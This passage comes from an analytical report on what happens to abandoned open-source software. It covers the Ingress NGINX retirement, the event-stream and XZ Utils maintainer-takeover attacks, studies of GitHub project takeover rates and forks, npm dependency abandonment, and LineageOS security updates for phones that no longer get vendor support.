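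Zhu and colleagues also checked 153 cases in which one copy of a project seemed to lack a security-related change made in another. They confirmed 83 (54%) as possible cases of a known flaw left unrepaired. That share does not apply to forks in general, because their software had picked out these cases as promising. Older versions of a single project have a similar problem. Research reviewed in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* found that maintainers seldom copied repairs into earlier versions still in wide use, which left thousands of packages exposed to flaws that had a fix.

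### Ingress NGINX

tokio-tar's maintainers stopped without telling most of their users. The maintainers of Ingress NGINX gave years of warnings, and they still found no successors. The program works with Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many computers, and directs traffic from outside to the right place. About half of such installations relied on it, according to research by the monitoring company Datadog that Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) cites. One or two people maintained it in their free time.

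James Strong, one of the two maintainers of Ingress NGINX, wrote that they had given the project five more years after its original maintainer stepped down. In 2024 they announced that they would wind it down and build a replacement, InGate. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) reports that even this announcement brought no more help, and InGate never became usable. In March 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that could give an attacker control of a whole installation, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity according to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026). In November 2025 Kubernetes announced that maintenance would end in March 2026.

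One user then did offer to help. In *ingress nginx EOL*, Ayo (2025) told a Kubernetes mailing list that his organisation relied heavily on the program and asked how to keep security updates going. Benjamin Elder, a Kubernetes contributor, replied that the time for that had been more than a year earlier: "Open source is built on trust, and building trust takes time." He added that anybody could fork the program.

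Ayo answered that a fork would lose much of the benefit of being a Kubernetes project, where many people look at the code and researchers know whom to tell about a flaw. Another participant suggested paying the maintainers. Strong replied that they lacked time and energy, not money, and that neither maintainer did the work as part of their job.

Ingress NGINX failed to find a maintainer, although the simple model of volunteering predicts that a program with this many users is almost certain to find one. Large companies used it and could have assigned an engineer, but each could also leave the work to somebody else. The work was also unattractive because the program's many options had become security risks. Kubernetes argued in January 2026 that the program could no longer reasonably be maintained, even with more people.

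The ingress-nginx maintainers fixed a newly found flaw in the project's last versions, which Strong (2026) announced on 13 March in *Ingress-nginx final releases*. The blogger thiagocruzrj (2026) dates the closing of the code repository to 24 March.

Several companies have continued the upkeep in a limited form:

- Chainguard, the security company that runs EmeritOSS, announced a fork on 22 December 2025, according to Traefik's *The Illusion of Safety* (2026). Chainguard's *Fork Yeah* promises repairs on a "best-efforts" basis and no new features, to give users time to move. Customers who pay get guaranteed repair times.
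- Microsoft promised critical security patches until November 2026 for the version built into its cloud service, in *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on and Ingress-NGINX* (2025).
- HeroDevs, which sells patches for unsupported software, supplies its own. It says that a flaw disclosed in May 2026 affects the retired versions.

Traefik, which makes a competing product, argues that relying on Chainguard's fork is not a security strategy. All of these companies have something to sell, and their promises do not show how quickly they fix faults. But their work qualifies Kubernetes' claim that upkeep was no longer possible. Patching a program for a year while its users leave is much easier than making it safe for the long term. Kubernetes also agreed to keep assigning catalogue numbers to flaws in the old code, including those that a fork's maintainers report,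 which partly answers Ayo's objection.

Users have had mixed success in moving off the program. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, about 60% of deployments still relied on it at the end of 2025, according to CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. CERN's staff were moving these deployments to other software and advised others to keep some spare capacity for such events. None of the alternatives is a direct replacement, so switching takes planning and engineering time.

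### Attackers who offered to help

The theft through the npm package event-stream shows why Elder was right to be cautious about handing over a popular program at short notice. In 2018, when the package had around two million downloads a week, its author, Dominic Tarr, handed it over to a stranger who had emailed him offering to maintain it. Tarr had not used it for years and got nothing out of the work.

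The new maintainer made some ordinary changes in September, then added a component that later received code to steal from users of one Bitcoin wallet. Programmers found the code in November while investigating an unexpected warning message. The npm registry removed the harmful versions and took over the package. The attack lasted about two months, and nobody had checked the new maintainer's work before it reached users.

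Tarr's decision largely followed Raymond's advice to owners who lose interest, though it looks careless in hindsight. The stranger was competent enough, but Tarr had no good way to check his intentions.

XZ Utils is a set of data compression programs included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for many years. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022 several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin explained that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. He gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

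Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a back door that could have let its owner into many computers over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. He published his findings on 29 March, before the releases reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions. Collin took back control, removed the back door and issued a clean release in May. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and many researchers suspect that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation.

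The original maintainer of XZ Utils never left, so the project was not abandoned. But he was tired and had no colleagues, which is close to abandoning a project, and the attacker, Jia Tan, exploited that. The case also weakens one reading of Elder's remark, because Jia Tan had spent more than two years building trust through real work. Having to build a long record makes an attack take more work, but the record does not prove good intentions, and a patient, well-funded attacker can build one.

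If a successor takes over a package under its old name, users automatically receive both repairs and any harmful changes. If the successor has to start a fork under a new name, users can decide whether to trust it, but many never switch, as happened with tokio-tar. Adoption by an organisation whose members review one another's changes is a middle option. It would probably have helped event-stream, but it might not have stopped Jia Tan, who hid the back door in places that reviewers seldom read.

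### The seven conditions in each case

The table rates each project on the seven conditions. For event-stream and XZ Utils, the ratings cover the period when an attacker was helping to maintain the project.

| Condition | LibreOffice | Apache OpenOffice | VeraCrypt | tokio-tar | Ingress NGINX | event-stream | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working materials | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
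| Live upstream | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Enough able users | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Open cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Testable repairs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
| Maintainers bear the cost of failure | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Partly |
| Outside check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

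Some of these ratings are debatable. VeraCrypt is rated "partly" for working materials because of its licence. tokio-tar gets the same rating because skilled users could copy its code but not publish under its name. Repairs are rated only partly testable where ordinary tests show that a program works but not that it is secure.

Every project had the code, so access to it does not explain why some did well and others badly. The number of able people who did the work is a better explanation, and LibreOffice is the only project with a clear "yes" on that condition. An outside check helped find faults, but in OpenOffice, tokio-tar and Ingress NGINX it did not provide anyone to fix them. A live upstream seems less necessary than it did in the provisional list, since LibreOffice and VeraCrypt both managed without one. LibreOffice had many paid developers, and VeraCrypt is a much smaller program.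 However, seven cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, and anyone rating the cases already knows how each one turned out.

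## How often abandoned open-source projects find new maintainers

Seven hand-picked cases cannot show how often abandoned programs find new maintainers. Researchers estimate this from GitHub's public records, which show who made each change to a project (a *commit*) and when. Avelino and colleagues found that 41% of popular projects that had lost all their core developers later gained a new one. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on almost twenty times as many projects and got 27%. The two studies differ much more on the share of projects that lose all their core developers, which Avelino and colleagues put at 16% and *Myth* at about 90%.

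### Finding core developers and departures

GitHub keeps no list of a project's core developers, so Avelino and colleagues inferred them from who had written the files. They scored each developer on each file by whether that person had created it and how many changes they had made compared with everyone else. They counted the highest scorers as the file's main authors. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group who were main authors for at least half its files. This group was one person in 57% of the 1,932 projects and two people in another 25%.

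The researchers recalculated the group once a year. They counted a member as gone if that person's last commit was at least a year older than the project's latest one. If all the members had gone and a later calculation added someone new, they recorded a takeover.

The paper's worked example is a project called Satis, with the developers' names changed. In January 2015 its only core developer was Alice. A year later the core developers were Alice and Bob, but Alice had made her last commit in August 2015 and Bob had made his in December. The calculation for January 2017 added Charlotte as a core developer, so Satis counts as taken over.

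Counting a core developer as gone after a year without commits is a compromise, because longer cut-offs wrongly count fewer developers as gone but take longer to detect real departures. Avelino and colleagues tested several cut-offs against the actual gaps between core developers' commits. A three-month rule would have wrongly declared 62% of the developers gone at some point, compared with 18% for a one-year rule and 5% for a two-year rule.

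### Two estimates of the takeover rate

Avelino and colleagues started with the 500 most-starred projects in each of six programming languages. They removed projects with incomplete or short histories, collections that were not software, and projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained. Of the remaining 1,932 projects, 315 had lost all their core developers, and newcomers had taken over 128 of those. In 86% of these 128 projects, only one person took over. Half of the newcomers had worked on at least 41% of their project's files.

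To include smaller projects, Nourry and colleagues took every non-fork GitHub project in a large public catalogue that had at least 20 stars, ten contributors and two years of history. Of these 36,464 projects, 32,689 had lost all their core developers at least once, and 8,849 of those had gained a new one. In 96% of the takeovers, only one new core developer stepped in.

The table converts both sets of results into outcomes per 1,000 projects. The right-hand column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.

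| Outcome per 1,000 projects | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Never lost all core developers | 837 | 104 |
| Lost them all and gained a new one | 66 | 243 |
| Lost them all and gained nobody | 97 | 654 |

The wider sample has more takeovers per 1,000 projects, although a smaller share of its abandoned projects were taken over. It also has nearly seven times as many abandoned projects that nobody took over.

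A project can keep receiving changes even if nobody takes it over. In Avelino and colleagues' sample, the typical project that gained no new core developer still received 126 commits after the old ones left, compared with 505 for the typical project that did. In the projects without a takeover, the commits came from minor contributors, who often did enough to fix a few faults but not enough to learn most of the code.

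### Why one study found 16% and the other 90%

Some of the gap comes from the choice of projects. The most popular programs on GitHub attract more contributors and company money than a program with 20 stars. Nourry and colleagues found that projects most often lost their core team in their first year, and that 70% of those that ever lost it did so within three years. Many small projects probably stop once they reach a working version.

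The rule for identifying departures can also miss the most completely abandoned projects. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as having left only if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest commit. If a project's only two developers both stop in December 2015 and nobody takes over, the project's latest commit is also from that month, so the rule finds no departure. Missing such projects makes abandonment look rarer and takeovers look more likely.

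Figures from Coelho and Valente give a rough idea of the size of this error. They found that 542 of GitHub's 5,000 most popular projects, or about 11%, were software projects that had received no commits for a year. Suppose the same share of Avelino and colleagues' projects had also received no commits for a year, and the researchers had counted none of them. The share of projects that lost their core developers would then be 27% instead of 16%, and the takeover rate would be 24% instead of 41%. This correction would remove the difference between the two takeover rates, but it would explain only a small part of the gap between 16% and 90%.

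Nourry and colleagues describe going through each project's history a year at a time and counting a developer as gone after a year without commits. They do not mention comparing that developer's activity with the rest of the project's, so their count probably includes projects where all commits stopped. It may also include projects whose only core developer took a long break and came back. In earlier research on 18 projects, which Nourry and colleagues summarise, 45% of core developers left for at least a year, and those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

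Nourry and colleagues' takeover rate would also be lower by the standard of Avelino and colleagues, who counted a project as recovered only if it had recovered from its most recent loss. Nourry and colleagues counted any project that had ever recovered. Projects in their data lost their core developers again at least 8,052 times, which can only happen if somebody became active in between. If that was always a new developer, only about 2,500 of the 10,518 recorded takeovers were still in place when the data ended, which would put the lasting takeover rate below 8%. Some of the repeat losses probably followed a founder's return instead, so the true rate is likely between 8% and 27%.

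### Which projects recover, and how soon

Both studies found that projects taken over had fewer files than the others, but their findings on age, contributors and commits conflict. Avelino and colleagues found that projects taken over were younger when they lost their core developers (a median of three years compared with four) and had fewer contributors (32 compared with 47) and commits (384 compared with 694). Nourry and colleagues found that the projects that recovered were older and had more contributors and commits.

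Avelino and colleagues suggest that an older project may be finished, and Nourry and colleagues suggest that an older project has had more time to gather users who need it. Both explanations could be right for different kinds of project. A small program may need years to attract anybody who could take it over, while a very popular one attracts them early and later has more chance of being replaced by something better. The differences may also be slight. Avelino and colleagues found a medium-sized gap in age, small gaps in contributors and commits, and a negligible gap in files. Nourry and colleagues report only that their differences were statistically significant, which even tiny differences can be in a sample of more than 30,000.

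In Avelino and colleagues' sample, 64% of takeovers came within a year of the project losing its core developers, 23% in the second year and 10% in the third. So about 26% of the abandoned projects were taken over in the first year. Of those still without a core developer when each later year began, about 13% were taken over in the second and 6% in the third. The figures for the second and third years are probably a little low, because some projects had lost their developers too recently for any takeover to show up in the data.

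Coelho and Valente studied 348 popular projects just before this point, when they had received five commits or fewer in a year. In the following year, 182 failed and 35 showed signs of recovery, defined as more than 15 commits. Sixteen of the 35 had attracted new core developers or passed to new owners. Help from outsiders therefore revived about 5% of the 348 projects within a year, and slightly more recovered without an obvious change of personnel.

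Data from package registries show a similar pattern. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues, 2025) covers 403,048 Java packages first released between 2014 and 2023. Of these, 206,768 (51%) counted as abandoned, meaning they had no new version in the last two years of the data. For most release years, about a quarter of the packages stopped getting new versions within a year of their first release.

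Of the packages that went silent for two years, only 11% to 13% later published another version, and this includes packages whose original developers came back. Hasan and colleagues concluded that such returns are very rare based on a lower figure, 6.6%, but that is a share of all packages, including those that never went silent.

### Revivals that last and revivals that fade

The number of takeovers doesn't show how many projects were still healthy a year later. Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Beyond the Grave*, looked at what happened next in scientific software, such as simulation programs that researchers write for their own field. In a catalogue of such projects, 12,570 had gone six months without a commit by August 2023, and 2,984 of these later showed new activity. The researchers had 75 students read the commits, discussions and documentation of 750 of them to work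 out why each project had stopped and what happened when it started again.

Only 209 of the 750 (27.9%) made a lasting recovery, defined as more than 100 commits after the gap and continuing activity. Another 237 (31.6%) recovered and then declined again. In 72 cases the revival consisted of five commits or fewer, and in 14 cases the only activity came from automated programs that do things like update version numbers. The rest recovered partially or not at all, or were unclear.

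Several features of the sample limit these figures:

- The students examined only projects that had shown new activity, so 27.9% is not the chance that an abandoned project recovers. If the same share applied to all 2,984 revived projects, about 7% of the 12,570 would have recovered in a lasting way.
- The researchers chose projects with more stars first, because these leave more evidence. The sample had a median of 170 stars, while the abandoned projects in the catalogue had nine. They suspect that false revivals are more common among obscure projects.
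- About 13% of the sample had never really paused. The catalogue's cut-off had caught them during an ordinary quiet spell.
- The researchers had to fill in some missing information about whether projects were still active. The order of the two largest groups depends on how they did so, although lasting recoveries were a minority either way.

Original contributors did most of the reviving. Among the 389 projects where the students clearly recorded who had done the work, previous contributors outnumbered new ones by 2.7 to one. The students also recorded what had set off each revival, and those results seem to show the opposite, with 60 revivals attributed to a new contributor and 22 to the original maintainer's return. But the students could choose only one cause for each revival. If an old maintainer came back to fix a problem with a newer operating system, the students might well have recorded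 the technical problem instead of the return.

Projects revived by newcomers were also the most likely to decline again. New contributors had taken over 48 projects, of which 28 (58%) recovered and then declined, while ten made a lasting recovery. Malviya Thakur and colleagues suggest that scientific programs contain specialist knowledge that a newcomer cannot get from the code alone. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the sample is small. If it is right, takeover rates overstate how well such programs fare after their authors leave.

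Projects with longer gaps in activity tended to fare worse. The median pause was three months for projects with lasting recoveries, six months for those that recovered and then declined, and nine months for those that did not recover. Even so, 36 projects came back strongly after more than a year of inactivity.

Malviya Thakur and colleagues also warn against treating any fixed period of inactivity as proof of abandonment. All 18,030 projects in their catalogue with usable dates counted as abandoned under a one-month cut-off, but only 8,010 (44%) did under a 36-month cut-off. The warning applies to the other studies too, since each used a cut-off between six months and two years.

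Some pauses are not abandonment. The students found no clear reason for just over half of the pauses they examined. Of the 308 they could explain, 156 came after a project had reached a stable release or completed its planned features, and 91 came after a maintainer left or burned out.

### Forks and the famous successes

LibreOffice and VeraCrypt are well-known forks that outlived or overtook the original program, and people remember them because they succeeded. Such successes are unusual. Only two of the 104 failed projects in Coelho and Valente's study had a fork that became popular in its own right. One was an audio player that other developers largely rewrote, and the fork had 70 contributors by 2017. The other was a tool for Android programmers, which Google forked and developed for its own use.

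Somebody collecting examples of successful rescues would find those two projects and might never hear of the other 102. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a group by its surviving members, and it also affects lists of successful takeovers. A list of 66 rescued projects is impressive, but by Avelino and colleagues' figures it would leave out 97 projects that nobody rescued. By Nourry and colleagues' figures the list would be longer, but the unrescued projects would still outnumber the rescued ones by more than two to one. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because a theft or a back door makes news and a quiet, harmless decline does not.

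Zhu and colleagues examined a much larger set of forks, 5,801,648 from 2,000 popular projects. Removing repositories that were not software left 2,900,824. Of these, only 3,820 had received a commit in the past year, had at least ten stars and contained at least 100 commits of their own, or roughly one in 1,500 of the original total.

That ratio makes forks look less successful than they are, because most people who fork a project never mean to run it independently. Counting by project is more informative, and 977 of the 2,000, almost half, had at least one active independent fork. This shows that developers can sustain independent versions of a program. But we can't infer how many would step in if the original stopped, because most of these popular projects were still maintained.

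Forks don't always get repairs promptly, even when the original project is still active. Zhu and colleagues tracked 33,767 commits from the day a developer wrote each one to the day it reached the last fork that adopted it. Half took about three days or less, but a tenth took more than 50. Almost three-quarters of the total delay came after the original project had accepted the change, while the forks had yet to copy it. These figures exclude the worst cases, the changes that never arrived.

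Some repairs made in one copy of a project never reach the others. Among 153 security-related cases, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 83 possible unrepaired flaws, some in original projects and others in forks. The flaws ranged from catalogued security holes in widely used components to missing safety settings in the way a program was built, so some were more dangerous than others. The researchers wrote demonstrations for 35 of them. They also submitted 73 changes of various kinds to test whether projects would accept useful work from related copies. When they wrote up the results, the projects had accepted three, and most of the others were still under review or discussion.

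### What users do when nobody takes over

Most users of an abandoned program do not maintain it, so the harm depends largely on how they respond. The main evidence comes from npm, the JavaScript registry. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) examined all of npm's widely used packages and, according to Hasan and colleagues, found that 15% were abandoned within six years. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* notes that most projects that depended on those packages kept them.

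Projects were more likely to remove an abandoned package if they had more mature rules for governance and for managing dependencies, or if the package had a public notice of abandonment. In the 2025 npm study, Miller and colleagues found that users also responded significantly faster when the owner had stated explicitly that the package had reached the end of its life. Writing a notice takes a few minutes, so even an owner with no time left for maintenance can do it.

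However, users do not always act on notices. Other npm research in the same overview found that 27% of packages that used other packages relied directly on at least one deprecated version, meaning one that its owner had advised users to move off. Including indirect reliance through other packages, the share was 54%. Owners often deprecate one faulty version while continuing to maintain the package, so these percentages do not measure reliance on abandoned software.

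When users do leave, the ones who remain may be worse off. Zimmermann points out that an unhealthy package becomes less likely to survive as projects move away from it, which endangers projects that would find moving too difficult. In the simple model of volunteering, each departure leaves fewer users who might take the package on. A public notice therefore helps most users leave but makes a rescue less likely.

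Abandoned projects vary widely in how many users they have. Of the 28 failed projects for which Coelho and Valente could count dependent projects, three had between 158 and 2,460 dependents, while most had five or fewer. Takeover rates give each project equal weight, so a rate of 27% could mean that volunteers rescue nearly all the widely used projects and let the rest go, or the reverse. A rate weighted by the number of users would distinguish these possibilities, but neither Avelino and colleagues nor Nourry and colleagues calculated one.

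### What repository records leave out

GitHub records show whether people are changing a program, which is at best partial evidence on the repair test and almost no evidence on the harm test. The typo corrections that kept new commits appearing in Apache OpenOffice's history would count as activity, although three security flaws had been open for more than a year. Malviya Thakur and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring quality because people read the commits, but they judged the amount and type of work, not whether the program was correct.

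Records of reported faults would help more. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 174 projects in which those with higher turnover among core developers tended to fix faults more slowly. According to the same overview, Kaylea Champion and Benjamin Mako Hill used reports of more than 461,000 faults in about 21,000 Debian packages to find packages that get too little work for the number of people who use them. Neither approach reveals faults that nobody has reported, and an abandoned program may have more of these because fewer people are looking for them.

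Takeover counts also don't distinguish helpful newcomers from hostile ones. If an attacker wrote enough of a project's code after its core developers left, the project would count as successfully taken over. XZ Utils would not appear in the figures as abandoned, and the researchers' method could not show that its maintainer was exhausted and under pressure.

Some maintenance is not publicly visible. When Coelho and Valente asked the owners of projects that had shown no activity for a year, 17 of the 118 who replied said they were still maintaining them. One had moved the project's website to a secure connection, which did not show up in the code, and another was working on an unpublished major new version. Companies can also repair their own copies of an abandoned program without publishing the result, or sell the repairs to customers, as HeroDevs does for Ingress NGINX. These companies and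 customers may be well protected even when the public version looks abandoned.

Avelino and colleagues and Nourry and colleagues both missed some rescues because they left forks out of their samples and looked for new core developers only in the original project. By that measure, a project like tokio-tar has failed, even though its users can switch to a maintained fork. Successful forks of failed projects seem too rare to change the overall rates much, but one good fork can be enough for the users of a particular program.

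## Community Android firmware on phones without vendor updates

Commit counts show that somebody is still working on a program, but not how much of it they can repair. This matters for phones because, although LineageOS has a named volunteer for each of several hundred models, no volunteer has the source code for a whole phone. How well they can maintain one depends on which parts the maker left open and how much Google publishes.

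### How volunteers build a system for an old phone

A community build of Android, which enthusiasts call a custom ROM or custom firmware, replaces most of the software that came with a phone. In its glossary, LineageOS uses *firmware* more narrowly to mean the layer of software that lets an operating system work with the hardware, such as the software that runs on the phone's modem. Community builds leave that layer as the maker wrote it.

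Making and installing a build takes seven steps:

1. Take Google's open Android code. LineageOS developers add their own changes to it, and every phone in the project shares the result.
2. Add the Linux kernel, the program at the core of the system that manages memory and hardware. Its licence obliges phone makers to publish the version they ship. Some publish the code without the history of their changes, and Inhishonor lists a new tool that compares such a release with the public history.
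3. Write the device-specific files, often called a device tree, which describe the model's chip, storage and other parts to the build software. LineageOS has no guide for this and advises volunteers to study how others did it for similar phones.
4. Copy the binary blobs from the maker's software. Wen, Shen and Wuensche (2024), in *Keep Me Updated*, explain that blobs have to follow a standard set of interfaces, so that Android can use any fingerprint reader in the same way. This is largely why an old blob can work under a newer Android.
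5. Test the phone and submit the work. The project checks it against a list of quality requirements before making it official. LineageOS warns that a phone can be 99% finished and still need months of work on one last function, such as encryption.
6. Build and sign the system. The signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a phone check that an update really came from the project and that nobody has altered it.
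7. Unlock the bootloader and install the build. The bootloader is the small program that starts the phone, and it normally refuses any system that the maker has not signed.

The last step depends on the maker's permission. LineageOS tells owners of one Xiaomi phone that they must first install a specific version of Xiaomi's firmware, and that they need a Xiaomi account to unlock the phone.

Unlocking also leaves the phone less secure. A locked bootloader checks the system for tampering each time the phone starts. Without that check, someone with temporary access to the phone can install an altered system, and malware that has taken deep control may survive a restart. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that users may study and change, repeatedly tried to relock the bootloader after installing LineageOS and failed every time. FSFE's *LineageOS review* calls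 this "a severe security drawback". LineageOS does not supply the key that the bootloader would need to recognise its signature, and it warns users that relocking can make a phone unusable.

The phones FSFE tested mostly worked. Banking apps generally ran, although some needed microG, a free replacement for the Google services that many Android apps rely on. Without microG, navigation apps that use Google's maps showed no maps, and several delivery and transit apps failed. Managing eSIMs, the built-in replacement for plastic SIM cards, did not work. An owner who needs one of those functions might reasonably consider the phone broken, even though its operating system is current.

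### From CyanogenMod to LineageOS

LineageOS began as a rescue of CyanogenMod, a volunteer-built version of Android that had become the most widely used of its kind. Some CyanogenMod developers had founded a company, Cyanogen Inc., which supplied a commercial version, Cyanogen OS, to phone makers. In December 2016 the company shut down its services and stopped development. The volunteers lost the servers that built and distributed CyanogenMod, and they could not rely on keeping the name, which the company owned.

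They still had the code, so they forked it. Trusted Reviews reported that LineageOS was ready to run on phones a few weeks later and had reached 531,647 installations nearly a month after that. Less than three months after the shutdown, Android Central reported in *Lineage OS surpasses 1 million active installs* that the figure had passed one million.

The most common phone in both counts was the OnePlus One, which shipped with Cyanogen's software. When Cyanogen closed, the phone's owners lost the supplier of their operating system, and more than 60,000 of these phones were running LineageOS within three months.

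This rescue was quicker than most takeovers of abandoned projects because the people who knew the code moved together, so nobody had to learn an unfamiliar program from its source code. One of the project's leaders, who left in 2026, had spent about seven years with LineageOS and another five with CyanogenMod, according to Inhishonor. The volunteers had to replace the company's servers, signing keys and brand, which was easier than replacing that knowledge.

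### Maintainers and users

LineageOS 23.2, released in February 2026, listed 148 devices and their maintainers. Of those devices, 82 (55%) had only one maintainer. One volunteer was listed for 37 devices and was the sole maintainer of 23. The list also includes phones that their makers still support, such as the Pixel 9.

By July the project had added another 38 devices to that version, according to *Summertime Updates!* (Inhishonor and Johnson, 2026). Twenty-five moved up from older LineageOS versions and 13 were new to the current list. The same update moved 14 variants of the LG G5, G6 and V20 to version 22.2. LG released these phones in 2016 and 2017 and later left the phone business. Seven people share the work on all 14 variants, which is more reliable than having one person per phone.

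LineageOS says it supports some old phones and not newer ones because "someone happened to love this device enough". Volunteers choose the phones, and the project does not take requests. Popularity helps, but unpredictably, because a phone needs a volunteer with unusual skills and a lot of patience. The chance that a given user will take on the work is probably far below the one in a thousand used earlier as an illustration.

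LineageOS ran on about 1.5 million devices at the time of a podcast interview with team members, 9to5Google reported, but that count is now old and there was no information about how many were in active use. Half of the project's users have one of five devices, according to LineageOS. If both figures held at the same time, several hundred other models would have shared about 750,000 installations, or a few thousand each. The project's statistics also include builds made by outsiders and copies running on desktop computers, so they overstate the number of phones that receive official updates.

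LineageOS can also end official support for a phone. The project usually builds only two versions at a time, and a phone that can't run either stops getting official builds. In March 2024 it retired version 18.1, shortly after Google stopped patching Android 11, the basis for 18.1. Fifty-two devices then received their last official build. The project also deletes old builds because it does not want to keep distributing insecure ones.

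### How long makers support their phones

*50 Shades of Support*, a study by Acar, Tuncay and colleagues presented in 2024, covers about 367,000 official security updates from four makers for nearly 600 devices from 2014 to 2023. It measures how long updates continued and how long each maker took to release a fix after Google announced it, which provides a baseline for judging whether volunteers are slow.

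| | Samsung | Oppo | Xiaomi | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 275 | 72 | 223 | 20 |
| Average time from first to last update | 757 days | 583 days | 170 days | About three years promised |
| Average number of updates | 16.5 | 8 | 3 | One a month |
| Average delay after Google's announcement | 140 days | 35 days | 32 days | None found |

The durations are somewhat too short because some of the phones were still getting updates when the data ended. The Xiaomi figures may be the least reliable, since the researchers had to take older updates from an outside archive. Samsung's average delay is misleadingly high because the company assigned some early fixes to its phones in batches, years after Google had announced them. Of the 256 Samsung devices with usable dates, 211 had an average delay of less than 70 days.

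The delay also depends on a phone's update schedule. It was about 24 days on a monthly schedule, 41 on a quarterly one and 63 on a half-yearly one. Makers often move a phone to a slower schedule as it ages, so its owner may face longer delays each year until support ends.

Phones on a maker's list of supported models can also miss updates. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 was on the list for monthly updates, but the versions that four US carriers sold had gone almost ten months without one. Acar and colleagues counted 142 known flaws in those versions, including six critical ones.

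*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026) extended the data to 567,000 updates for 904 devices from six makers, up to 2024, and again found large differences between makers, types of device and regions. Attackers could exploit about 90% of the known flaws in unpatched phones with little effort and without any action by the user.

Acar and colleagues also estimated how many known flaws phones accumulate after their last update, by matching each phone's Android version and chip with published flaws. On average, a phone had 76 known, unrepaired flaws in its first three months without support, 382 after two years and 600 after five years. About 50 were critical, and nearly all of those appeared in the first two years. Roughly 27% of the flaws could be attacked over a network.

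These are counts of possible weaknesses, and nobody tested whether each one worked on each phone. They are also weak evidence of how many phones criminals broke into. The slower growth after two or three years may partly reflect how people record flaws. Google's bulletins list only the Android versions it still supports, so flaws in older versions can go unrecorded.

In practice, the owner of a phone that no longer gets vendor updates often has to choose between a LineageOS build and no patches at all. The volunteers do well by that comparison, though the repair and harm tests set a higher standard.

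### How quickly LineageOS passes on fixes

In FSFE's tests, LineageOS developers typically merged all the fixes in Google's monthly bulletin within the first week or two of the month. The project builds new versions for most phones weekly or every two weeks, so a fix might reach an owner in one to four weeks. Acar and colleagues found about the same delay for phones on a maker's monthly schedule, and longer delays for many others.

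FSFE's result comes from one group's experience with a few phones, so it is weak evidence about several hundred models. The project does not promise regular builds even for officially supported phones, and a broken build or an absent maintainer can delay a model's next build for longer.

LineageOS also has to wait for the fixes that Google holds back for quarterly releases. LineageOS 23, released in autumn 2025, included fixes up to August but lacked more than 100 that Google had already given its Pixels in September, according to heise online's *LineageOS 23 based on Android 16 is ready*. LineageOS users therefore waited much longer than a week or two after owners of new Pixels got those fixes.

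For older versions, the pattern changes with age. Inhishonor and Johnson described the state of each in July 2026:

| LineageOS version | Android version | Fixes from Google's bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 23 | 14 to 16 | Merged each month |
| 18 to 20 | 11 to 13 | Complete up to July 2026 |
| 16 and 17 | 9 and 10 | Complete up to November 2025 |
| 14 and 15 | 7 and 8 | Further behind |

Google stopped patching Android 11 in early 2024, but more than two years later volunteers were still *backporting* fixes to the LineageOS version based on it, which means rewriting them to fit the older code. Inhishonor and Johnson credit five people with the work, one of whom leads it.

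This suggests that a small group can maintain software for a while after its upstream drops it, as long as the upstream still fixes something similar. The work gets harder as the old and new code diverge, and versions 16 and 17 were eight months behind. Inhishonor and Johnson wrote that they "can’t guarantee complete (or even partial) security" for some of the older versions. Most owners won't benefit directly from these backports, because the project doesn't usually make official builds of versions this old, so somebody has to build the system from the repaired code.

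### Blobs and the limit of outside repair

Volunteers can copy fixes into the Android system and the kernel, but not into the blobs, whose source code they lack. Qualcomm, for example, shares the source code of its graphics software with phone makers under a confidentiality agreement, but not with phone owners. The open part of the driver, in the kernel, handles basic tasks such as power and memory, while the blob does the complicated work.

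Wen and colleagues examined the graphics blobs in about 13,900 releases of Android system software from 2018 to 2024. Around 82% of the releases contained an outdated blob. These blobs were 273 days behind on average, and the worst were more than three years behind. The phone makers had the source code or could get newer blobs, so they fell behind mainly because they did not do the work. Makers' support is therefore a lower standard than it sounds, at least for graphics blobs.

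Graphics blobs are especially worrying because Android loads them into every app that draws on the screen, and a web page can pass instructions to them through the browser. Wen and colleagues tested recent Qualcomm blobs with automatically generated graphics programs and found 289 bugs, some of which were security flaws while others only gave wrong results. They also showed one way a web page could exploit such a flaw. An old blob on an orphaned phone may contain many of the same faults.

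A maintainer can sometimes take a newer blob from another phone that has the same chip and still gets updates. This postpones the problem until support for that phone ends.

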